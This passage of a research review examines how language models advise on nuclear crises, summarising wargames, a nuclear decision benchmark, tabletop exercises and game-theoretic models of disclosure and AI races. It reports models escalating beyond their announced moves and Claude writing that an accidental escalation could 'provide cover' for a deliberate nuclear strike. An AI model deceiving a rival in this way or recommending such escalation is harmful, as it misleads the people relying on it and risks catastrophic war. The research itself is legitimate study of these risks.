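Payne's games also cast doubt on the idea that rivals will be safer if they can believe each other. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they turned to nuclear options by turn 4, and the game ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear warnings. These were single games with different scenarios, so they are weak evidence, but they illustrate that believing a rival can make a leader more aggressive or more relaxed, depending on what the rival seems likely to do.

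Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels they went beyond what it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Its opponents did not adapt, although they could see its record over recent turns.

The accidents in the games resemble the malfunctions that an incident notification would report. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only that model had the information that the change was accidental, although it could disclose this in a public statement. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In most of the passages that Payne quotes, the model wrote about how to exploit the confusion. Claude, for example, wrote that its accidental escalation "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. A government that suspects its rival of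 thinking this way has good reason to doubt a message about a malfunction.

The game's rules encouraged some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threatening cities earned much less territory until either side had reached 450, so the rules rewarded reaching it. Nuclear fighting destroyed military forces, but a side could still win afterwards. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Payne's results are therefore better evidence of how the models respond to incentives and deadlines than of how often they would recommend using nuclear weapons to a real government.

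### Asking a model the same question five times

Rivera and Payne used invented countries, and Lamparth's US-China crisis had no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how models would advise real countries on nuclear policy. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and some of the wording turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

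The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In an escalation scenario, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using nuclear weapons. The main measure was the share of answers that recommended either nuclear option.

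That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

These rates look much less alarming than Payne's, even though both studies tested GPT-5.2. But each benchmark answer responded to a single question, while Payne's models had many turns to escalate, often while losing to a rival that was also escalating. A low benchmark rate therefore does not show that a model would stay restrained through a long crisis.

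The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of cases the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

Such inconsistency could matter in a headquarters where several people use the same model. Suppose the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If three officers each ask it the same question once, there is a 49% chance that at least one will get that recommendation. The inconsistency would also make it hard for the government to tell a rival what advice its software gives.

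The average share of nuclear recommendations varied widely with the country the model was advising, from 31% for North Korea to 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and Pakistan, for one, threatens early nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier, broader foreign policy benchmark in which seven models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Which country gets the most aggressive advice may therefore depend on the questions asked.

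Wording had a smaller effect. When the team added sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Jensen and colleagues wrote all the prompts in English. Touchent found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. A test in English may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a Chinese or Russian officer would get from the same model.

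The fixed list of options left out some answers that matter for information sharing. In the arms control scenarios, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. But when the researchers repeated a sample of the questions and added "None of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The escalation scenarios had no option to ask for more information, consult allies or send a private signal, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model would advise a leader to contact a rival before acting.

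Jensen and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to the model versions they tested. None of these experiments covers the more capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released.

### Making the models less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter argue that users can greatly reduce escalation without technical training. They repeated Rivera's simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, using the scenario that begins without a conflict. They kept the same eight countries, 14 days, 27 actions and scoring system, but either changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, or added a short instruction. They ran each version ten times.

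| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, usual instructions | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Told to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

With the usual instructions, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across the ten runs. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, no country took any. Tension still rose over the 14 days in every version, but it rose less with the de-escalation instruction.

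These results show that the same model can give very different advice under different settings, so a model's name is not enough to predict its behaviour. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment gives only limited support to that conclusion because it did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. All eight countries also had the same settings and instructions, so none faced a rival that was trying to exploit its restraint. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage of it.

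A low temperature makes a model's answers more predictable, but they can still be bad. In the earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models differed widely in how much they escalated, even at a temperature of zero. Users can also change a model's settings and instructions in seconds, so a rival that hears about them in peacetime would have little reason to assume that they will be the same in a crisis.

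### People with machine advisers

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) examines how people would use AI in a nuclear crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the study with sponsorship from the US State Department's arms control bureau. In a table-top exercise, policy specialists and AI researchers played advisers to a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. As the crisis developed, they had to decide what to do with AI that combined intelligence data, supported decisions and helped choose targets, and to deal with attacks on the decision-support system.

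The exercise produced observations from discussions but no escalation score. Players trusted human sources more than machine ones, and Wehsener and colleagues leave the size of this gap for future research. Some players said that decision-makers have learned how much to doubt a human report but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others thought that people overestimate the accuracy of intelligence from human sources.

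The players distrusted the systems but were willing to leave them running during the crisis to collect better data on their accuracy, though some did not want to act on the output. They fairly easily accepted a program for reducing casualties, but a program for estimating the risk of escalation was much more controversial.

The players also worried that a rival rushing to deploy AI would skip tests of its reliability. Some saw a dilemma in encouraging more thorough testing, which would reduce the risk of an accident but could also give the rival better weapons. One suggestion was to tell the rival that the players' own systems were still at the research stage. This shows that people in a crisis may see a use for disclosure, but the exercise does not establish whether the rival would have believed the message or been reassured by it.

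The AI researchers were concerned that some of the systems in the exercise might be unrealistic. The policy specialists could not judge this, and tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand. Wehsener and colleagues think the results would probably have been very different without the researchers, because they knew which technical questions to ask.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a follow-up event in April 2025, where more than 60 officials, technical experts and others discussed four scenarios with different levels of AI and human oversight in nuclear command. It sets out the scenarios but does not report what the participants concluded.

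### From simulations to real command systems

The experiments with language models leave out the commander, so they cannot show whether a commander would follow a model's advice. Players in the 2023 exercise discounted what machines told them, but automation bias could lead people in a real headquarters to trust machines too much. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together.

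A real decision-support system would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, and might behave differently from the public version of the same model. All the models in these experiments generate text, so the results don't show how software that looks for missile launches in satellite data would behave.

The experiments are more useful for showing what changes a model's advice than for their exact rates, which depend heavily on the rules of each game and the options on each list. Deadlines, the country being advised, the model's temperature setting and simple repetition all changed the advice. An official can test the government's own software for the same effects before describing it to a rival.

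### Knowing or not knowing about a rival's AI

Most of these experiments did not vary what the players knew about the other side's AI. Rivera and colleagues, for example, told every model that AI was also running the other countries. The exception is *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about games it held in early 2023.

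The 29 players all had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power with an ally under threat from another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned that Purple's AI was roughly equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

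CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis always got worse. It began with a dispute, continued with limited strikes on the ally and ended with large conventional attacks, some of them on Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The players chose from 24 responses and rated the risk of nuclear escalation from 1 to 6.

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
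|---|---|---|---|
| Types of first response | Mix of diplomatic, economic, military and other steps | Similar mix | No |
| Strength of first response, from 1 to 6 | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No |
| Preferred targets | Systems that support decisions | Weapons | No |
| Expected reaction to limited military action | Limited conventional retaliation | The same | No |
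| Expected reaction after the large attacks | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | The same | No |
| Response to the large attacks | Limited strikes | Heavier strikes, still conventional | Yes |

The last row is the most direct experimental evidence here that ignorance of a rival's AI can make a conflict worse. Players who did not know how Purple used AI argued for hitting hard to compensate. Earlier in the game, they had wanted both sides to understand each other's AI because they thought this would increase stability. They also increased surveillance to learn about Purple's systems, although some feared that Purple would see this as a threat.

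The result could easily be a coincidence. CSIS reported six comparisons and found a significant difference in only one. If knowledge of the rival's AI had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would still be about one in four. The members of each group also discussed the crisis together, so a few persuasive players could have swayed the rest. CSIS wants larger games with more players from outside the United States.

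The players who knew about Purple's AI still discussed how to slow down, deceive or confuse the software that advised its leaders. They hoped this would give people more time to think, but Purple might have seen it as an attack on its command system. A government that describes its decision-support software to a rival could therefore be showing that rival what to target. After the large attacks, the informed players were also more worried than the other group about a limited nuclear strike.

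In the CSIS games, the players learned about Purple's AI from their own intelligence services, so they had no reason to suspect that Purple was lying, and the games did not test an exchange of information. No group learned that Purple's AI was far better than Green's. That knowledge might have frightened the players more than not knowing. A future game could give one group an intelligence estimate and another group the same facts in a statement from Purple. The statement could be false in some games. Comparing the groups would show how much players discount a rival's word, and how much harm a false statement does when they believe it.

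## Deciding whether disclosure would calm or provoke a rival

No player in the CSIS games had to decide whether to believe a rival's own account of its AI. A government that wants to inform a rival directly has to consider why the rival would believe it and what the rival would do next. Experiments are almost no help here, so most of the relevant work is in game theory, which analyses what each side would do if it pursued its own interests and expected the other to do the same. Some models predict that disclosure will calm a rival, and others that it will provoke one. They differ mainly in what the rival can do with the information.

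### How secrets can lead to war

War is expensive, so two governments that agreed on how a war would end could both do better by accepting a similar settlement without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a settlement that both prefer to war.

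Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 units to each, and a war would cost each 10. If both believe that State A has a 50% chance of winning, each expects 40 from a war (50 minus the cost). Any division that gives A between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. Now suppose A has secretly developed targeting software that raises its chance to 80%. A now expects 70 from a war, but State B still believes that the odds are even and will not give up more than 60. They fight, although if B had known about the software, both would have preferred a division giving A between 70 and 90.

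A state could tell its rival about its military software, but a state without such software would also gain by making the same claim, so the rival has little reason to believe it. A demonstration might convince the rival, but it might also show the rival how to defeat the software.

The commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. If B learns that A will be much stronger in two years, A may promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can force it to keep that promise. B may then prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and puts more weight on commitment. It warns of a pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops AI far more capable than people. Honest disclosure could make such a war more likely, because the weaker state would learn how little time it had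 left.

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals can keep secrets from each other for decades without fighting. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular war began to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, sharing information may lower the odds of war, but a single crisis that ends peacefully is very weak evidence that it did.

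### How ambiguity can deter

A weak state may be safer if its rival does not know how weak it is. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. They find that ambiguity can substitute for acquiring the weapons, so the small power has less reason to build them.

Suppose a big power would gain 1 unit by attacking a small state without such weapons and lose 4 by attacking one that has them. It will hold back if it thinks the chance that a state has them is above 20%. If three of ten small states have the weapons and all ten refuse inspections, the big power attacks none of them. If all ten admit inspectors, the seven without weapons become targets and have a strong reason to arm.

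Baliga and Sjöström also find that hiding information can lead to serious mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

A state can also be ambiguous about its intentions. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models the US refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan against China. A firm promise to defend Taiwan might lead it to spend less on its own defence, while a promise to stay out would invite an attack. In the model, deterrence is strongest when neither China nor Taiwan can put a probability on American intervention and each plans for its worst case, so that China acts as if the United States would fight and Taiwan acts as if it would not.

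These models offer support for secrecy about whether and when a state would retaliate, but much less for secrecy about whether its warning software works. A rival that is unsure about retaliation has reason to be careful, but if it fears a launch caused by a software error, it has reason to put its own forces on alert or even to strike first. A government can refuse to say what would trigger retaliation while stating plainly that no program can order it.

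Some governments may still hope that a reputation for automatic retaliation will deter attacks on their leaders, as Soviet officials apparently did when they considered a fully automatic mode for Perimeter. Such a reputation could deter a deliberate attack, but it would also make the other side more afraid of every technical fault.

### When rivals learn who is ahead

Rivals are also competing to develop new military AI, and what they know about each other's progress may affect how carefully they test it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a powerful but dangerous military technology. State i has a research capability x_i and chooses a level of safety s_i between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is:

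k_i = x_i − s_i

Its chance of winning depends on how its performance compares with that of its rival, state j:

Pr(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) ÷ (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever it does, and if m is very large, even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. The winner then puts the technology into use, which succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states. State i's expected payoff is:

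s_i · Pr(i wins) + (1 − η) · s_j · Pr(j wins)

A state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, where η (eta) is its enmity towards the rival. If η is 1, the state considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose two equally capable states both choose a safety level of 0.8, and η is 0.9. Each can expect a payoff of 0.44. One of them considers cutting its safety level to 0.6.

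| | Small leads matter little (m = 1) | Small leads are decisive (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning after the cut | 55% | 88% |
| Its expected payoff after the cut | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Cutting safety benefits a state only when a small lead is decisive. Its rival then has the same incentive to cut safety, and if both do, both become less safe and neither gains a lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, weak states take the most risks because they know they are probably behind, and most of the danger comes from races they win. When capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the states. A leader that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but in a close race both states take more risks.

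In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes no risk. The chance of disaster is 50% if the gap is 0.45 and 90% if it is 0.09.

Public knowledge usually lowers the risk because luck plays a large part in most research, so cutting corners gains little even in a close race. It raises the risk when small leads are decisive and enmity is high. In the main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and η is 0.9, the effect reverses at about m = 6.

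Nobody has measured m for military AI, so officials cannot look up whether disclosure would calm or provoke a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low early in a project and rises as the remaining steps become clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent far more on speed and relatively less on safety. This suggests that rivals should start sharing information about their capabilities early, before the remaining steps are clear to either of them.

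The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

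Honest Soviet disclosure might have slowed the American build-up, but it would have ended a bluff that Khrushchev was using to win concessions. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite 2008 research by Meirowitz and Sartori, who argued that states keep their capabilities secret to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a wide gap between rivals to slow a race when the gap is public. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme, which he had previously given low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and gap, and they differed in many other ways.

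Early-warning AI also differs from the technology in the basic model because both rivals will probably use it, whichever gets it first. Emery-Xu and colleagues add a version in which the loser's safety level also affects the chance of disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. Nuclear rivals are in a similar position, because a false alarm on either side could start a war that destroys both.

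### When a safety warning reveals progress

A government may want to warn others about a danger without revealing its own progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses a model of two AI companies to show why this can be difficult. One company finds, and can prove, that its system has a dangerous capability. A public warning would help defenders, for example by showing them which software to repair. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so the competitor would also learn that the company may be ahead, and might speed up its own research.

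Ding's main real-world example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic thereby warned everyone of the danger and also revealed that it had a model that could find such vulnerabilities. Ding notes that public records do not establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

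This example uses Ding's formulas and assumes that 60% of laboratories that find a danger are advanced. The competitor will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the laboratory behind a warning is advanced. If it does, an advanced laboratory loses 2 units and a less advanced one loses 1, because the advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead. A laboratory also loses between 0 and 5 units by preparing a warning, with every amount equally likely. The reward for a warning, b, includes the laboratory's own benefit from better defences and any payment or publicity.

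A laboratory issues a warning if the reward, b, is greater than the cost of preparing the warning plus the expected loss from the competitor's reaction. If x is the chance that the competitor speeds up after a warning, the share of laboratories that warn is (b − 2x) ÷ 5 among the advanced ones and (b − x) ÷ 5 among the others.

If the competitor never reacted to warnings, 60% of them would come from advanced laboratories, and speeding up would be worthwhile. If it always reacted, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile. It therefore reacts just often enough to keep the share of warnings from advanced laboratories at 40%:

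0.6(b − 2x) ÷ [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)] = 0.4

Solving this gives x = b ÷ 2.8. With a reward of 1, laboratories issue about 86 warnings for every 1,000 dangers they find, and the competitor speeds up after 36% of them, or about 31 times. Doubling the reward to 2 doubles the number of warnings to about 171. But the competitor then speeds up after 71% of them, or about 122 times, four times as often as before.

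Someone who judged the policy only by the warnings would miss this effect, because they would see twice as many warnings, all of them true, with the same share coming from advanced laboratories.

With a reward of 1, the model also allows an outcome in which no laboratory warns, because each expects its competitor to speed up after any warning. Ding considers this outcome less plausible because a less advanced laboratory would have more to gain from warning than an advanced one, so the competitor should not take an unexpected warning as a sign of progress.

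Each warning also improves defences, so more acceleration does not necessarily mean more accidents. Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. If warnings did not reduce the risk, the laboratory would not accept the burden of issuing them. Outside rewards remove this guarantee. In one of Ding's examples, with different numbers, the risk is lowest when the total reward is about 2.5 units, but above about 5, warnings do more harm than good.

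A warning does not always provoke a reaction. In the example above, the competitor would never speed up if only 30% of the laboratories that found dangers were advanced. Ding also notes that news of the laboratory's progress would discourage the competitor if the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome.

### Hiding a warning from the competitor

Ding also considers a confidential channel through which a laboratory can send its evidence to defenders without the competitor seeing it. Suppose the channel reaches fewer defenders, so a confidential report brings a reward of 1.8 instead of the 2 from a public warning. A reaction from the competitor would reduce an advanced laboratory's reward by 2. The laboratory will therefore still warn publicly if the chance of a reaction is at most 10%, because the expected loss is then no more than the 0.2 difference.

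The chance that the competitor speeds up after a public warning settles at 10%. If it were higher, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. A public warning would then no longer suggest that the sender was advanced, and the competitor would have no reason to speed up.

| For every 1,000 dangers found, with a public reward of 2 | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
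| Public warnings | 171 | 253 |
| Confidential reports | 0 | 115 |
| Chance that the competitor speeds up after a public warning | 71% | 10% |
| Times the competitor speeds up | 122 | 25 |

The confidential channel more than doubles the total number of reports and cuts acceleration by about four-fifths. In Ding's own example, adding it makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. These results assume that the channel never leaks, since a competitor that could read the reports would react to them as it does to public warnings.

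### Hidden progress makes restraint harder

Companies and governments that observe each other over many years can make their own restraint depend on the other's. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed, slower speed, which raises the level of capability that is safe. If either company exceeds that level, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk tends to grow the further above it the company goes. The companies can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety does.

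If the danger is low enough, companies cannot sustain restraint, however much they know about each other. They can sustain it when the danger is high enough, even if progress is hidden. At levels in between, whether they can sustain restraint depends on how long a company can hide its progress before releasing a product.

If the safe pace is half of full speed, a company that secretly races for six months before its competitor notices gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. The competitor can then race too, but it can't erase the lead. If detection takes too long, cheating becomes too attractive and restraint collapses. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten this delay by revealing internal progress before release, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

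Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness can make a close race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it helps sustain restraint. These findings are compatible. States in the first model choose their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how hard to compete. Companies in the second model can also use it to detect cheating and respond. For two governments, the benefit of openness therefore depends partly on whether they have an understanding to enforce and would notice a violation soon enough to react.

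### Trading knowledge for restraint

A state that is ahead could also offer knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that accumulate AI discoveries until one makes a breakthrough that gives it a lasting advantage. In the proposed deal, the leader shares its older discoveries and the other state stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The state that is behind saves the cost of research, and fewer accidents happen because it receives only technology the leader has already tested.

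Sometimes both states will accept the deal only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the other state prefers to race, and if it is three or more ahead, the leader sees too little threat to justify sharing. Making it less harmful to lose the race rules out the deal at any gap, because the leader then has less to fear from a race.

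The leader could offer money instead, but its lead would then keep growing until the other state was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. If the other state foresees this, it may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the other state close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the agreement.

Stafford and Trager find that deals can sometimes survive without reliable monitoring. The state that is behind may decide that secret research is not worth the expense and the risk of an accident that would expose it. If the leading state can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one at fixed intervals. But a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, and the other state could not tell this from cheating.

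Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. They cite research that found states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although states that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

The United States and China seem unlikely to make a deal of this kind if it requires one of them to accept second place in AI permanently. A narrower bargain, in which each gave up a particular dangerous use of AI in return for technical help, would require less of both. But Stafford and Trager did not model this bargain, so their results cannot show whether it would last.

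### Safety gains that encourage riskier use

Sharing safety knowledge can backfire, although it seems less risky than sharing knowledge about capabilities. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that repeatedly choose between deploying a new military technology and waiting until they understand it better. A state that deploys it can choose a more powerful version or a less powerful but safer one. Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state uses it, but also makes states more willing to use it.

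In an example with fairly low enmity, both states are cautious as long as the most powerful version they can build has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time they deploy it. Below about 17%, both always deploy it. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. A much larger improvement would make a disaster less likely, because the lower risk per deployment would outweigh the more frequent use.

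Similarly, if a rival's advice helped a government halve the false alarms from its early-warning system, the government might feel confident enough to adopt launch on warning. The remaining false alarms would then be much more dangerous.

A safety improvement is more likely to help when enmity between rivals is higher, because bitter rivals are already willing to deploy dangerous technology. So the rivals who would benefit most from sharing safety methods may also be the least willing to share them.

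The model also suggests that close races are not always the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high, a capable state that is somewhat behind may gamble on technology it does not understand, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. By contrast, in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a close race between states that know each other's capabilities leads both to cut corners on safety. An official who knew only that a race was close could not tell from these models whether disclosure would be safe.

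### From companies to nuclear rivals

Ding's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model are about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The other race models are about states, but they describe technology development over long periods. None of these models describes two nuclear powers that have only minutes to interpret a message.

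The worst a competitor can do in Ding's model is speed up its research. A rival state could also raise its alert level, exploit the weakness it has just learned about, or attack. Ding assumes that a warning contains no technical details that would help the competitor, but a useful warning about a military system might have to include some.

A confidential channel also works differently between states. In Ding's model it helps because the defenders receive the report and the competitor does not, but a government that wants to reassure a rival has to let the rival receive the message. The government can still keep the message from the public, allies and other potential enemies, but it can't stop the rival from drawing conclusions about the sender's progress. If the danger is in software that many countries use, a government could ask a neutral technical body to pass on the warning without naming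 its source.

Companies in Ding's model can prove what they report, but a state in a crisis may not have time to prove that a software fault caused an alert. The two states would then face Fearon's problem of private information again.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's finding that the estimated time until a rival's new weapon is ready predicts a preventive attack by a strong state better than the fact that the rival is building it. Telling a rival that a new command system will be working next year, or that the current one will be out of service next week, could therefore suggest when to attack.

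The higher stakes between nuclear rivals favour disclosure. An AI accident might cost a company a lot of money, but a nuclear war could destroy both states. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, so nuclear rivals should have an especially strong interest in preventing accidents if their leaders believe the danger is real.

### When disclosure should help

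Disclosure is most likely to calm a rival that fears something worse than the truth. The Soviet Union had far fewer missiles in 1961 than the United States had expected, and a state today may be using much less AI in its nuclear command than its rival assumes. If the truth is worse than the rival thinks, disclosure will probably alarm it. The disclosing state would then do better to fix the problem before explaining what it changed.

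The rival also needs a reason to believe the statement. The disclosing state can offer a way to check the facts, or it can give up something that a dishonest government would be unwilling to give up, such as an option needed for a surprise attack. Without either, the statement will not help much, though it may do little harm.

A government should then ask what the rival could gain by acting on the information. Suppose a fault disables a state's early-warning radars for a day and its forces behave oddly as a result. To use invented numbers, the chance that the rival attacks out of fear might be 3 in 1,000 if the state says nothing and 1 in 1,000 if it explains the fault. But explaining would also reveal that a surprise attack would be easier than usual. If the state has submarines that could retaliate anyway, this might add only 0.1 in 1,000 to the chance of attack, so explaining makes war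 less likely. If all its weapons are vulnerable, it might add 5 in 1,000, and silence is safer.

Sharing news about progress is safer early in a technology's development, when a small lead is unlikely to decide the outcome. Later, a government can still explain how people control its systems without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough. But if the purpose is to enforce mutual restraint, each side needs regular information about the other's progress, soon enough to respond to cheating.

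Governments should also be careful about rewarding disclosure for its own sake. Ding's example suggests that officials who judge an exchange by the number of warnings could encourage more warnings and intensify the race those warnings provoke. They need to watch what the rival does after each warning, including whether it changes its research plans or puts its forces on alert.

A rival that expects an explanation may read silence as a sign of attack, so a government should promise only explanations it can keep providing. A promise to explain certain kinds of events, with a clear procedure for when communications fail, is safer than a broader promise that the government might break in a crisis.

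## Choosing what to disclose

A government that wants to reassure a rival about its military AI can describe its doctrine, hand over its code or disclose something in between. The table lists seven kinds of disclosure, from least to most sensitive.

| Disclosure | Danger it addresses | Cost to the discloser | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of doctrine | Fear that a machine can order a launch; actions that cross an unknown line | Less ambiguity and less freedom to change policy | Act just short of the line |
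| List of uses ruled out | Fear of automatic retaliation or nuclear-armed drones | Loss of those options | Work out which uses remain |
| Testing standards | Accidents with software that a state rushed into service | Little, if the standards are general | Make its own weapons more reliable |
| Notice of exercises and deployments | Mistaking routine activity for an attack | Loss of surprise | Follow, jam or capture the forces involved |
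| Incident reports | Mistaking a fault for an attack | Embarrassment and an admission of weakness | Learn which systems fail, and when |
| Evaluation results | Doubt about whether a system is reliable | Exposure of its error rates | Recreate the conditions in which it fails |
| Technical details | Suspicion that the other disclosures are false | Loss of secrets about software and sensors | Copy the system or look for ways to fool it |

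The order of sensitivity can change with the level of detail. A doctrine that specified how many incoming missiles would trigger retaliation would be more sensitive than a report of a minor fault that engineers repaired a year ago.

### Four sets of proposals

Most of these options appear in four sets of proposals. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Paul Scharre, covers military AI in general and weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each measure without endorsing any. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Private companies develop most of these models, so they could carry out many of the workshop's measures themselves. The other two sets, by Wehsener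 and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, concentrate on nuclear weapons.

All four sources discuss shared testing standards and some kind of hotline. They differ more over how much to reveal about a particular system. CNAS considers describing how a military tests its AI without describing what the AI can do. Shoker and colleagues go further and include test results and data sets. Wehsener and colleagues' most demanding testing measure is a multilateral agreement with inspections. Su and colleagues propose that each nuclear power publicly declare its strategy for using AI and later share safety practices with the others.

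Wehsener and colleagues sort their measures into four categories: limits on the use of AI, shared standards, better crisis communication, and education and knowledge sharing. Within each category, they rank measures by how much effort and international collaboration they require, from one official's public remark to an agreement among many states. The ranking can help a government judge what it could achieve soon, but it is a poor guide to how much sensitive information a measure would reveal. A treaty on human control might take years to negotiate and reveal almost nothing about anyone's software, while an engineer could disclose a warning system's error rates in one email.

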